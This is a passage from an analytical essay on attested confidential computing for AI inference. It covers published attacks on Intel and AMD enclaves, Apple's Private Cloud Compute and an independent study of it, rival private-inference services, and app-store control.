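| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA indirectly | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, and keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope |
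| Root seed extraction, May 2026 | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator's control of the server, with no physical access | No special hardware | The secret behind all of a chip's attestation keys | AMD said it had fixed the first flaw in 2021 and took no action on the other |

The four attacks from 2024 and 2025 exploited the connection between the processor and its memory. BadRAM used a memory module that misreported its size, as SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections* explained. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quoted the researchers' warning that an administrator could carry out the attack through software, without physical access to the server, if the manufacturer had left the module's settings unlocked. AMD's firmware now checks for such false reports when the server starts, and the attestation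 report shows whether the check finished.

Some of the same researchers then got past the start-up check with Battering RAM, an attack that stays inactive until the server is running. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of them work, described the flaw as part of the hardware's architecture, which makes it hard to fix with software. It suggested that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. AMD announced no fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, because its published description of SEV-SNP excludes attacks of this type from those the technology is meant to stop.

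Another group, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, developed WireTap and TEE.fail, which targeted the keys that sign attestations. WireTap obtained one from SGX, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. TEE.fail extended the result to newer memory and to TDX. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) traces the weakness to a performance decision. Intel's original SGX for personal computers encrypted memory in a way that hid repetition, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. To reach a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a simpler method in which the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, so someone watching the memory traffic can learn from the repetitions.

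Earlier researchers had estimated that equipment for watching that traffic cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves had argued that such attacks were practical only in well-funded laboratories. Chuang and colleagues watched the traffic using second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000. With the stolen Intel key and an NVIDIA attestation borrowed from a different computer, they ran a chatbot that passed both companies' attestation checks without any enclave protection.

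In another demonstration, the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and verification software gave it Intel's highest trust rating. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reported that the attack takes about 15 minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer deceived by a forged attestation would see the check succeed.

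Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations. Both companies had excluded such attacks in their documentation beforehand, and Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. But many customers buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator, who by definition has physical access. The boundary is also less firm than the announcements suggest, since AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from late 2025 and early 2026 for another physical attack that AMD considers out of scope.

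### The AMD root seed

The May 2026 attack is more damaging to the makers' position because it falls within their own threat model. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the server's software and firmware but never touches the hardware. SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from that attacker, who might be a rogue administrator or a remote hacker.

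Shen and Qin used only software to attack EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They extracted the root seed by exploiting a flaw in how the security processor loads firmware and missing protection around the fuses that hold the seed. With the seed, they could produce valid attestations for any firmware version, including versions the server was not running. Other researchers had obtained these secrets in 2021 by interfering with the processor's power supply, which usually means opening the server.

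The researchers reported the firmware flaw to AMD in January 2026 and the fuse problem in April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) called exploiting the firmware flaw a "legacy attack" that AMD had mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on modern firmware. AMD told them that the fuse problem needed no action, because an attacker would have to exploit the firmware flaw first.

This reply does not solve the customer's problem, because the operator chooses which firmware a server runs. The operator could install a version from before the fix, extract the seed, and sign false reports that the server is fully up to date. AMD had introduced separate keys for each firmware version to prevent this kind of fraud. An update cannot remove the faulty code, which is built permanently into the chip. AMD's certificates identify the chip's generation, so a cautious customer can still refuse attestations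 from Milan processors, but would lose the use of servers that AMD still treats as sound.

### Why a leaked attestation key matters more than a leaked secret

If an attacker steals the hospital's encryption key from one enclave, the records protected by that key are compromised. With a stolen attestation key, the attacker can sign a statement that any program is running safely inside an enclave, even if it is running on an ordinary computer that records everything. The hospital and any other customer who accepted that chip's signature would then send their records to that computer. More careful checking would not help, because the signature and certificate are genuine and the attacker can copy the expected measurement from a legitimate server.

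The attacker still has to get people to connect to the false machine, which is difficult for an outsider but easy for a company that runs an AI service, since it decides which server answers each question. The risk also grows with the number of chips a verifier accepts, just as a browser's risk grows with every certificate authority it trusts.

How long the damage lasts depends on which key leaked. The chip maker can revoke a single chip's certificate, but only if someone discovers the theft. On AMD servers, a firmware update also changes the signing key, so a stolen key becomes useless once verifiers require the newer version. A stolen root seed, however, remains useful after every update. The worst case would be a leak of the maker's own root key, which would let a thief certify chips that do not exist, but none of the five attacks obtained one.

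### What the attacks say about controlling the hardware

Supporters of integration can fairly argue that four of the five attacks generally required physical access to the server. A company that designs its own machines and guards its building can search deliveries, watch technicians and keep strangers away from the memory slots. A customer who accepts any genuine Intel chip, wherever it is, has none of this protection. The borrowed NVIDIA attestation also supports their case. It passed because the two companies' chips attested separately and the check did not establish that they were in the same computer. A company that made both chips could have linked them at the factory, although the attack also depended on a stolen Intel key.

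The other faults were within a single supplier's design, not at a handover between suppliers. Intel chose its own memory encryption, and AMD designed the fuses, the firmware and the keys that depended on them. A fully integrated company would have had to make similar choices, perhaps under the same pressure to improve performance, and there is no general reason to expect it to choose better.

Guarding the building also does little against software attacks. One was the 2026 root seed extraction. Another was Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware reported let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestations on AMD's processors, without physical access and with a 100% success rate. AMD accepted that this attack was in scope and announced fixes for the affected processors in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*.

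Integration also changes what an enclave protects against. A company that makes the chip, owns the building and writes the software has fewer outsiders to guard against, but no independent party is left to check its conduct. Its customers are better protected against a thief in the data centre but somewhat less protected against the data centre's owner. Apple faces a version of the reverse trade-off now that part of Private Cloud Compute runs on Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware.

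### Proof of Cloud

A customer can get some of the benefit of a guarded building without buying everything from one company. Ordinary attestation identifies the software but not the server's location, so an operator can claim to use a reputable data centre while running the server in a garage. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding evidence of location to the attestation, which they call Proof of Cloud.

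One method of checking where an enclave is running uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records which software a computer started and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key, much as Intel certifies the processor's key. If some of the measurements in the TPM's record match those in the enclave's attestation as expected, and both signatures are valid, the verifier concludes that the enclave is running on a machine in that company's data centre. A forger would have to defeat two trust anchors belonging to different companies.

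The researchers built a working version on Google Cloud servers with TDX and proved that, under their assumptions, an attacker could not combine evidence from different machines. It does not yet work with AMD's enclaves, which record measurements only at launch. Several of the researchers work at Flashbots, whose BuilderNet system was one of TEE.fail's test targets, so they had a practical reason to want a defence.

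The design assumes that a large cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That is plausible if the company is acting on its own initiative. It is less convincing if someone bribes a technician or a government issues a secret order, because the company might never know about the bribe and might have to obey the order.

Other schemes address the same question. AMD can give an approved cloud company special signing keys but does not appear to offer them to other organisations. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, which cover only Intel's enclaves, let a server's owner sign a statement about the server. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared public register of chips and their locations. Its members admit machines by majority vote and may inspect them in person.

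Sakurai's TEE Anchor is the simplest of them. An organisation signs a certificate for the identification number of each processor it owns, and the verifier checks that the number in the attestation is on a valid certificate. The check took about 5 milliseconds in tests, against several hundred for the TPM checks in Proof of Cloud. It works with enclaves from Intel and AMD, and with an emulated version of Arm's. Sakurai works for Acompany, the Japanese firm that published the tool.

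A key stolen from a second-hand server would be useless against TEE Anchor, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to a processor that is not on the organisation's list. But if a hacker used Shen and Qin's method on a listed Milan server inside a well-guarded data centre, the stolen seed would belong to an approved processor, and the hacker could use it to sign false attestations from anywhere. Evidence of location protects customers from people who can reach the hardware, but protection from everyone else depends on the chip itself.

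Location checks also affect who can take part. Chuang and colleagues observed that several blockchain projects began adopting them after TEE.fail. Some of these projects had let anyone with a suitable server at home join. If they now accept only machines that a recognised cloud company vouches for, they become more secure, but a few large companies control who can join. Web certificates work in a similar way, with an open protocol and a small number of enforcers.

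### What the attacks say about open designs

Advocates of openness conclude instead that more disclosure might have exposed the fuse problem before AMD sold the chips. Shen and Qin describe AMD's security processor as a black box. They found no public documentation of how it protected the root seed, so they had to reverse-engineer the design. When AMD published part of the firmware's source code in 2023, an outside researcher soon found several faults, including typing errors and missing input checks.

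Advocates also stress that outsiders found all five attacks because they could get the hardware. Researchers bought servers and memory modules, took them apart and published the results without the maker's permission. If Intel had kept its chips in its own data centres, the encryption would have been just as weak, but customers might have gone on trusting it.

Disclosure would probably not have prevented every flaw. Researchers had been publishing attacks based on repetitive memory encryption since at least 2021, and Intel still sold processors that used it. Fixing it would have reduced speed or capacity, and customers could not choose a different encryption engine for the same chip. Even with an open chip design, a buyer cannot easily confirm that the finished chip matches the published drawings. There is strong evidence that outside inspection finds faults, but much weaker evidence that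 an open design would have contained fewer of them, since no open enclave has been used or attacked to a comparable extent.

### Why a count of flaws cannot decide the matter

It is tempting to list the published flaws in each kind of system and declare the shorter list the winner. The trouble is that

published flaws = actual flaws × the share that researchers find and publish

Researchers might, for example, find 20 of the 40 flaws in a chip that anyone can buy and study, while outsiders find only five of the 100 flaws in a closed system. Judged by known flaws, the closed system would look four times as safe, although it has two and a half times as many flaws in total.

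Companies that invite scrutiny add to their own lists of known vulnerabilities, so a longer list is partly a sign of good practice. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) reports that Google reviewed Intel's TDX, examined 81 possible routes of attack and confirmed 10 flaws. A rival that refused such a review would have had 10 fewer flaws to report. AMD (2026) likewise published a group of vulnerabilities in February that its own staff and outside auditors had found.

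The number of recorded flaws also depends on how the maker defines a flaw, so a company can shorten its list by promising less protection. TEE.fail forged attestations from fully updated Intel servers, but Intel did not assign it an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities because it considers the attack out of scope. Anyone counting entries would therefore miss it. Fabricked does have an entry, with a moderate severity score of 5.9 out of 10. AMD classified all the techniques demonstrated in *SNPeek*, a toolkit for detecting leaks from its enclaves, as known and out of scope.

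### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test would compare two systems that do the same job, such as answering private questions with a large AI model. One company would control every layer of one system, and several suppliers would share control of the other. Independent teams would attack both with the same budget, time, documents and sample servers to take apart. They would agree on the rules beforehand and publish their failed attacks as well as their successful ones, because a determined team's failure to find a flaw is also evidence.

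The teams would need to play different attackers: a hacker who controls the server's software, a technician left alone with the hardware for an hour, and an employee of the company that approves the software. I expect integration to do best against the technician and worst against the employee, because the employee would have fewer independent people to get past. The results could show customers which arrangement suits the threat they fear most.

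The useful measurements would be how much it cost to forge an attestation, how many customers an attacker could deceive with one stolen key, whether any of those customers could have noticed, and how many days passed before all verifiers rejected the key. A count of successful attacks would again be too crude. Testers can already buy the hardware they need from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The integrated company does not sell its servers, so it would have to lend some to the testers and let them publish whatever they found.

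## What outsiders can check: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple does not sell the servers behind Private Cloud Compute, so researchers cannot buy one and take it apart as they did with Intel's and AMD's chips. Instead, Apple gives them the servers' software. When Apple announced the service in 2024, it set itself the requirement that outsiders be able to test its privacy promises and confirm that the servers were running the software they had tested. Apple called this verifiable transparency.

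The service is therefore a good test of whether a closed system can be made auditable. Outsiders can fairly easily confirm which program a server runs, but it is much harder for them to establish what that program does with a user's question. For the hardware, they have to rely on Apple's own account and on auditors that Apple hires.

### A request from the phone to the server and back

When the woman with the worrying medical result asks her question, Apple promises that its servers will not keep it and that nobody, including Apple, can read it or trace it back to her. Her phone and Apple's servers go through these steps:

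1. The phone shows Apple's identity service that it is entitled to use the system and receives a long-lived token.
2. It exchanges that token for a batch of one-time tokens, each meant to pay for one request.
3. It asks for available servers. A load balancer, which does not know who is asking, proposes a small group.
4. The phone compares each server's attestation with the transparency log and encrypts the question so that only servers that pass can read it. The long-lived token goes inside the encrypted message.
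5. It sends the message, with a one-time token attached, through a relay that another company operates.
6. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token. A server then decrypts the question, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
7. The server deletes the data.

The tokens have to show that a phone is entitled to an answer without showing which phone it is. Apple uses blind signatures for this, in which the signer never sees what it signs. In simplified form, Apple's token service publishes the numbers n and e and keeps a matching private number d. The phone invents a token t, picks a random number r and sends

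b = H(t) · rᵉ mod n

The service signs b by raising it to the power d. Since (rᵉ)ᵈ = r mod n, the result is

bᵈ = H(t)ᵈ · r mod n

The phone divides by r to get H(t)ᵈ mod n, a valid signature on t. When the phone later sends the token with a question, Apple can tell that it signed the token but not for whom.

The relay hides the phone's internet address, which would otherwise identify the user, from the Apple servers that can read her message. The relay's operator can see the address but cannot read the message. The user can still be identified if Apple and the operator pool their records, or if she types her own name into the question.

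Spreading requests over many servers protects people from targeted attacks. Suppose an attacker has secretly taken over 10 of 10,000 servers, and each question goes to one server at random. A single question then has a 0.1% chance of reaching the attacker. For someone who asks 500 questions, the chance that at least one gets there is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

The attacker would collect scattered questions from many people but could not target a particular politician without taking over much of the server fleet, which somebody would probably notice.

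Deletion depends on several layers of software and hardware. Apple says the server has no remote login or general-purpose logging system, and that only pre-specified types of logs and measurements can leave it. The program that runs the model deletes each request when it finishes. The server also discards the encryption key for its storage every time it restarts, so any data a fault left on the disk becomes unreadable.

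### What Apple publishes and what it keeps

| | What outsiders get | What Apple keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | The compiled programs of every production release, including startup and Secure Enclave firmware | The names inside the programs that would help people read them |
| Source code | Selected components, such as those that check attestations and filter logs | The rest, and any way to rebuild the exact programs |
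| Testing | A research environment that runs the releases on a Mac with demonstration models | The production models |
| Hardware | A written description and an auditor's report | The servers and the factory records |
| Rewards | Up to $1 million for a reported flaw | The decision about what qualifies |

Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish the programs, or less if related software updates come out sooner. Until then, phones may trust a release that no outsider can read, so a dishonest release could do harm for three months. But the log already holds the release's measurement, and whatever Apple publishes later has to match it, so Apple could not pass off a harmless program as the one that had been running.

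The missing rebuild process matters more. A build is reproducible if anybody who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program, bit for bit. A reviewer could then read the source, compile it and check that

H(Build(source)) = measurement in the log

According to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders cannot do this with Apple's software. They can use the published source as a guide, but they have to work from the compiled program to learn what a server actually runs, and that takes more skill and far more time.

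Outsiders can check even less of the hardware. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and arming a tamper switch. It says several of its teams then inspect the server again in the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Outsiders cannot repeat these inspections remotely. Apple also commissioned Ernst & Young to examine its controls over the system that prepares servers for use, and the firm's report appears in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). The report covers the year to 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres. Such an audit is useful but does not guarantee security, since DigiNotar had also passed its audits before it was breached.

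### The first independent study

With *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, five researchers from the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt in Germany became the first outsiders to reverse-engineer the software on customers' devices and publish the results. They worked mainly on a Mac mini with its system protections switched off, then confirmed that a special research iPhone used the same software.

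The researchers' main finding favours Apple. The devices follow the published protocol, so the service is not just an ordinary cloud service marketed as private. But when the researchers altered the tokens on their own machines to see how Apple's live service would react, the results did not always match what Apple had published.

| What the researchers sent | What the live service did | What Apple had published |
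|---|---|---|
| Tokens that did not belong together | Accepted them | Documentation of a check that they do |
| A one-time token that they had already used | Accepted it two to five times, then refused | A design in which each token works once |
| An expired one-time token | Refused it | An expiry time |
| A blank long-lived token | Refused it | Source code that checks the token |
| A long-lived token without a valid signature | Accepted it | Source code that checks the signature |

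None of this let the researchers read anyone's questions. The tokens mostly protect Apple from unauthorized use of its computers, and an unauthorized user would still have needed a valid one-time token. The researchers did not establish why tokens could be reused, but the cause may be mundane. Every gateway needs an up-to-date record of used tokens to refuse them, and a delay in sharing that record would produce about this pattern.

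The signature check is more instructive. It exists in the source code, so a careful reader would have concluded that Apple's servers perform it, but the live service behaved as though it were switched off. Published source code shows what a system could do, and only tests of the running service revealed this discrepancy.

Another finding bears directly on privacy. Each one-time token contains a number computed from the long-lived token and a random value called a salt:

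number = SHA-256(long-lived token, salt)

Anyone who holds all three pieces can link a one-time token to the long-lived token it came from, and so can tell which requests belong together. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the server that handles the request. That server is supposed to delete them, and the phone's next request will probably go to a different server. Blind signatures were meant to make linking mathematically impossible, but at this step users depend on software to delete what it has received, which is weaker protection.

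The researchers also found that users have little control over what leaves the device. On the version of macOS they examined, the Mac corrected spelling and rewrote text locally, but sent text to the cloud to summarise it or turn it into a table. The software chose between the two without telling the user, and had no setting for keeping everything on the device.

At the time, other developers had no interface to the service, which limited research as well as business. To send questions of its choice, the team had to disable core protections on its own Macs. It also had to gather tokens from several lab devices because of Apple's daily limits. The team ran standard multiple-choice tests between December 2025 and March 2026. The model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported when the researchers used the prompting method from Apple's 2024 tests. With step-by-step reasoning, its score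 was between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. Apple has since introduced new models, so the scores are out of date.

They also confirmed that the model's answers did not depend on earlier questions. A service that keeps no questions would behave this way, but so would one that stored every question and never used it in an answer.

### Apple's response and the interface for developers

Apple thanked the researchers, who had reported the problems before submitting their paper. It clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks. That response is defensible for the reused tokens, since the risk falls mainly on Apple, but less satisfactory for the link between tokens, which puts users at risk when they cannot see whether a server has deleted what it received.

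At its June 2026 developer conference, Apple opened the cloud model to other companies' apps. Apple (2026) said in a video for developers that an app already using the model on the phone can switch to the larger cloud model by changing a single line of code. Developers pay nothing to use it. Each user gets a daily allowance of requests, which is larger for iCloud+ subscribers.

Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute* limits the offer to members of the App Store's Small Business Program whose apps have had fewer than two million first-time downloads, and Apple must approve each account. A developer who outgrows the limit has six months to move to another service. The app's users would then lose Apple's protections unless the new service offered something comparable.

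The interface should make some research easier, because a small developer can now send custom questions without disabling a Mac's security. But it gives outsiders no new view of the servers. In the same video, Apple told developers that researchers, whom it did not name, had independently verified that the service never stores data and uses it only to answer requests. The German study confirmed that devices follow the protocol and that answers show no trace of earlier questions, but it could not observe whether the production servers deleted anything. It would have been fairer for Apple to say that researchers had independently examined the service.

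### A program's identity and its behaviour

Better access to Apple's servers would still leave a gap that isn't specific to Apple, because attestation identifies a program but doesn't show how it behaves. Husain and Nguyen quote a 2004 paper by Haldar, Chandra and Franz, which says that cryptography "is not suitable for certifying behavior" and gives Microsoft's email program, Outlook, as an example. A signed statement that a remote computer runs a certain version of Outlook is useful only to someone who already knows how that version behaves, and people usually know this because Microsoft has told them.

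Husain and Nguyen built their two simulated photo servers, one of which secretly kept data, to demonstrate the same point. As a control, they removed the dishonest server's measurement from the log, and the client program then refused to use that server. The checks were working properly, but they tested whether a server's measurement was in the log, while a worried user would want to know whether the server kept their data.

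What the dishonest server kept looked like a by-product of training an AI model. Consider one artificial neuron in the first layer of a network, which multiplies the picture x by a set of weights w and adds a number b, called the bias. Training software works out how much the network's error L would change with each weight and with the bias. For a single picture these quantities are related by

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂b) · x, and therefore x = (∂L/∂w) ÷ (∂L/∂b)

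The gradient for the weights is the picture multiplied by one number, and the gradient for the bias is that number, so anyone who has both can recover the picture by division. A 64-by-64 colour picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, which at four bytes each take up the 48 kilobytes that the server stored. The method does not work on every network, and individual photographs would be harder to recover from a gradient averaged over many. But a company can truthfully say "we delete your photograph" while keeping a gradient from which anyone could rebuild a small version of it.

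A user would have been very unlikely to notice, because the dishonest server was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower in the main test, and an ordinary mobile connection varies by much more than that. Larger files did not make the delay easier to detect, because a network that trains on small pictures stores the same 48 kilobytes whether the original photograph is one megabyte or a hundred.

Code inspection can close much of this gap. On Apple's own servers, a reviewer can start with the points where data leaves the machine, because a stolen gradient is useless until it gets out. Apple allows only a few kinds of data to leave and has published the source code of the component that filters the logs. Checking these few exit points thoroughly is much easier than understanding every line of an operating system.

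Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company used Apple's research environment to find a flaw that could have let an attacker in a privileged network position leak sensitive information. Apple fixed it and paid $150,000, the most it had offered for attacks from that position. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rates it as medium in severity and lists every release before the fix as affected. Phones would have accepted all those releases, because the servers were running exactly the software that Apple had logged. The attestation was correct, but finding the flaw required a person to read and test the software.

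Inspection has limits too. Reviewers have to examine settings and AI models as well as ordinary programs, and Husain and Nguyen point out that a model's weights can produce complicated behaviour that a reviewer can't trace to any line of code. The company also has to assess the flaws that outsiders report. eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* describes a seven-person team that said ChatGPT had helped it identify more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks. Apple's new quota on open reports at first stopped the team from submitting one that turned out to be real. AI tools may give transparency logs the careful review they have lacked, but a company that invites inspection then needs enough staff to work out which reported flaws are real.

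Husain and Nguyen want Apple to forbid its photo-processing software from computing or keeping anything it does not need, to block storage and outgoing connections by default, and to let independent reviewers confirm both. They also consider designs that would rely less on trust. The phone could develop the photograph itself, though Apple moved that work to the cloud to protect it from a compromised phone. Several companies could each process a scrambled share of the data so that none saw the whole, but this would be very slow for large photographs.

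### The move to Google's data centres

Since June 2026, some of the most demanding requests have gone to servers in Google's data centres with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's own security chip, Titan. Apple still runs its original servers alongside them. The new servers use the kind of hardware that researchers had repeatedly broken, and Apple says it does not rely on secure enclaves alone. It also commits to publishing all the software on the machine, including the layer beneath the enclave that cloud companies normally keep private, and to preventing any administrator from bypassing that software.

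Apple takes two further precautions against forged attestations. At least two trust anchors from independent suppliers must vouch for the software on any part that could leak users' data if an attacker took it over, so a thief with a stolen Intel key would also need to defeat NVIDIA's or Google's. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the fleet. The ledger should expose a machine from outside the fleet, such as the one from which the TEE.fail researchers borrowed an NVIDIA attestation, provided that the ledger is checked before the machine receives any questions. Apple does not describe that step in its announcement.

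Using more suppliers makes forgery harder, because an attacker has to deceive several of them at once. It also adds places where an ordinary mistake could expose data, since a serious flaw in any one supplier's chips might be enough. Google both makes the Titan chip and controls the building. If Titan is one of the two anchors, a dishonest Google insider would work for the company that makes one anchor and have physical access to the other, so the arrangement would protect less against that insider than two independent anchors would.

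The move changed the five choices behind the word "open" unevenly.

| | Apple's own servers | Servers at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read the specification | Anyone | Anyone, with an updated security guide promised for later in 2026 |
| Who may implement it | Apple | Apple, with parts from Google, Intel and NVIDIA |
| Who can inspect the running code | Anyone, mostly as compiled programs | The same, plus open-source software for the layer beneath the enclave |
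| Who decides the trust list | Apple | Apple for software, though the hardware keys lead back to its suppliers |
| Who may run the verifier | Apple devices and researchers | Apple devices and researchers |

Only inspection became clearly more open. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google's account of the project, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that the two companies built the open-source layer specifically so that outsiders could examine it. Apple also promised researchers in its bounty programme access to live servers in a special research mode. That would do much to resolve the German team's difficulty, since a test on a real server can reveal a check that somebody has switched off.

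Apple kept full control over approving the software. An Apple device will trust only software that Apple has signed, whoever owns the machine it runs on. This prevents Google from quietly installing its own version, but it leaves users as dependent on Apple as before. InfoQ (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed the financial terms, the capacity or the regions involved. The regions matter to users because they determine which governments could send officials to the data centers.

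### Private inference at Google, Meta and Anthropic

Apple's competitors have adopted much of the same design. Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for requests too demanding for a phone. The system runs on Google's own AI chips. Google says that only attested software can run on the trusted machines, administrators cannot get into the system, and the machines check one another before exchanging data. NCC Group (2025), a security company, assessed the attestation, the relay that hides users' addresses, the log and the controls on outgoing connections. It reported its findings to Google, which said it had fixed some of the problems or was working on them. NCC Group also noted that the system depends on proprietary hardware and on Google's central system for managing its computers.

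An outside assessment can go deeper than volunteers can by inspecting compiled programs, because the company can show specialists things it would never publish. But the assessment covers only one point in time, and the public has to trust the assessors. Apple's approach lets anyone inspect every release, but gives them less material to examine. The two methods complement each other, and a careful company would use both.

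Meta announced a similar service, Private Processing, in April 2025 to let WhatsApp's AI features work on encrypted messages without Meta reading them. Its design also combines anonymous credentials, a relay and secure enclaves, but Meta planned to have another company keep the log of approved software. In that respect it is more open than Apple's, because an independent log-keeper makes it harder to show different records to different people. Anthropic was at an earlier stage in June 2025, when it published a study of confidential inference with the security company Pattern Labs. The study sets out design principles and risks, and covers protecting AI models from theft as well as users' data from the provider.

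Companies without the resources of these four can now rent the components. Google Cloud rents out machines whose processor and graphics chip both produce signed attestations. It quotes a start-up that handles sensitive workplace conversations and chose the machines for these attestations. A small firm can therefore offer a form of attested privacy without designing a chip, but its customers still need a way to find out what its software does.

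Google has moved away from Apple's central promise. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced lasting memory for the service. An assistant could then remember on a laptop what its user had told it on the phone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, described this continuity as the aim of the plan. Many people will want that, but it makes an inspector's job harder. On a server that should keep no user data, any stored copy of a question is evidence of a fault. Once a service keeps personal data deliberately, reviewers have to work out who can unlock each copy and for what purpose, and whether it disappears when the user deletes it.

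## Lock-in and control of distribution: the record of app stores

A developer who wants to use Apple's private cloud model needs Apple to approve their account and then their app, because in most countries iPhone owners can install apps only from Apple's App Store. Apple opened the store in 2008, and Google opened what is now Google Play a few months later. The history of the two stores shows what companies do with a trust list that other businesses can hardly avoid.

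### From the developer's account to the customer's phone

Suppose a small company writes a photo-editing app for the iPhone. It goes through these steps:

1. The company opens a developer account. Apple checks its identity and charges $99 a year, a fee that Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says helps to prevent fraud.
2. The company signs the app with a certificate from Apple and uploads it.
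3. Software and human reviewers check the app against Apple's guidelines, which cover malicious code, privacy, taste and payments.
4. If the app passes, Apple adds its own signature, and iPhones will run it.
5. The phone's operating system keeps the app apart from other apps and asks the owner before letting it use the camera, location or contacts.
6. If Apple later finds a problem, it can remove the app from the store or close the company's account.

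Android controls distribution less tightly. Developers can sign apps with their own keys, and users can change a setting to install apps from outside Google Play, known as sideloading. Google scans these apps too, but traditionally they have not needed its approval.

Each of these controls can protect users, and each can also earn money for the store's owner or hold back its competitors.

| Control | How it protects users | How it serves the owner |
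|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | A banned fraudster finds it harder to return | The owner can shut out a rival |
| Code signing | The phone rejects altered or unknown programs | The phone also rejects other stores |
| Review | Reviewers catch some malware and scams | Reviewers enforce the payment rules |
| Permissions | Apps can reach less personal data | The owner can reserve useful features for its own products |
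| Removal | New users cannot download a harmful app | Developers have to take the owner's threats seriously |
| Payment rules | Customers have one place to get refunds and cancel subscriptions | The owner collects a commission |

In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to the iPhone version of its game Fortnite to avoid Apple's commission. Apple removed the game from the App Store the same day and closed Epic's developer account two weeks later. Apple would have used the same two controls against a company that was stealing passwords.

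### Malware inside and outside the stores

Google's Android security report for 2018 found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that installed apps only from Google Play, and on 0.68% of devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. The store's checks may not account for the whole difference, because people who look for pirated games outside the store take more risks in general.

Platon Kotzias, Juan Caballero and Leyla Bilge used data from the antivirus company NortonLifeLock, where two of them worked, to study 12 million Android devices in 2019. About 0.6% of the apps that people installed from Google Play were malicious or otherwise unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other Android stores. But Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations, so it still delivered 67% of the unwanted ones.

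In August 2025 Google said it had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, without explaining in the announcement how it had counted. The three ratios, roughly 8, 5 and 50, differ so much partly because they measure different things. All three favour the official store, and all the data came from companies that run an app store or sell antivirus software.

The evidence on iPhones is weaker, since Apple allowed no rival stores anywhere until 2024. Apple has cited figures from the network company Nokia in which Android phones had about 15 times as many infections as iPhones. But the two operating systems also differ in how they isolate apps and how quickly owners receive updates, so the gap can't be attributed to store control alone. Apple also reported rejecting 1.9 million of 7.7 million submissions in 2024, but Apple can reject an app for breaking a payment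 rule as well as for containing malware.

The figures support the view that screening apps reduces malware, but they don't show that the company doing the screening must also own the only app store.

### What the reviewers missed

A "nudify" app uses AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Apple's and Google's app stores both forbid such apps, and Google's rules specifically mention apps that claim to undress people. Yet in January, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) announced that the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, had found 55 of them on Google Play and 47 in the App Store. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps* put their combined revenue at more than $117 million, and the stores take a share of that revenue. Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen apps after the researchers and CNBC contacted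 them.

Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* then tested whether the stores were leading people to such apps. Researchers opened new accounts, searched for seven terms such as "nudify" and "face swap", and tried the first ten results for each on AI-generated pictures of women. Of the 46 different apps that Apple's store returned, 18 could show the woman nude or in very little clothing, as could 20 of the 49 from Google's. These are shares of the results for suggestive searches, not of the stores as a whole. In three of the searches on Apple's store, the top result was an advertisement, sold by Apple, for a nudify app.

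The stores listed 31 of the apps as suitable for minors. The *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) from Senator Ossoff's office quotes a pupil who said that classmates no longer felt safe coming to school after fake nudes circulated there. Google said that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store.

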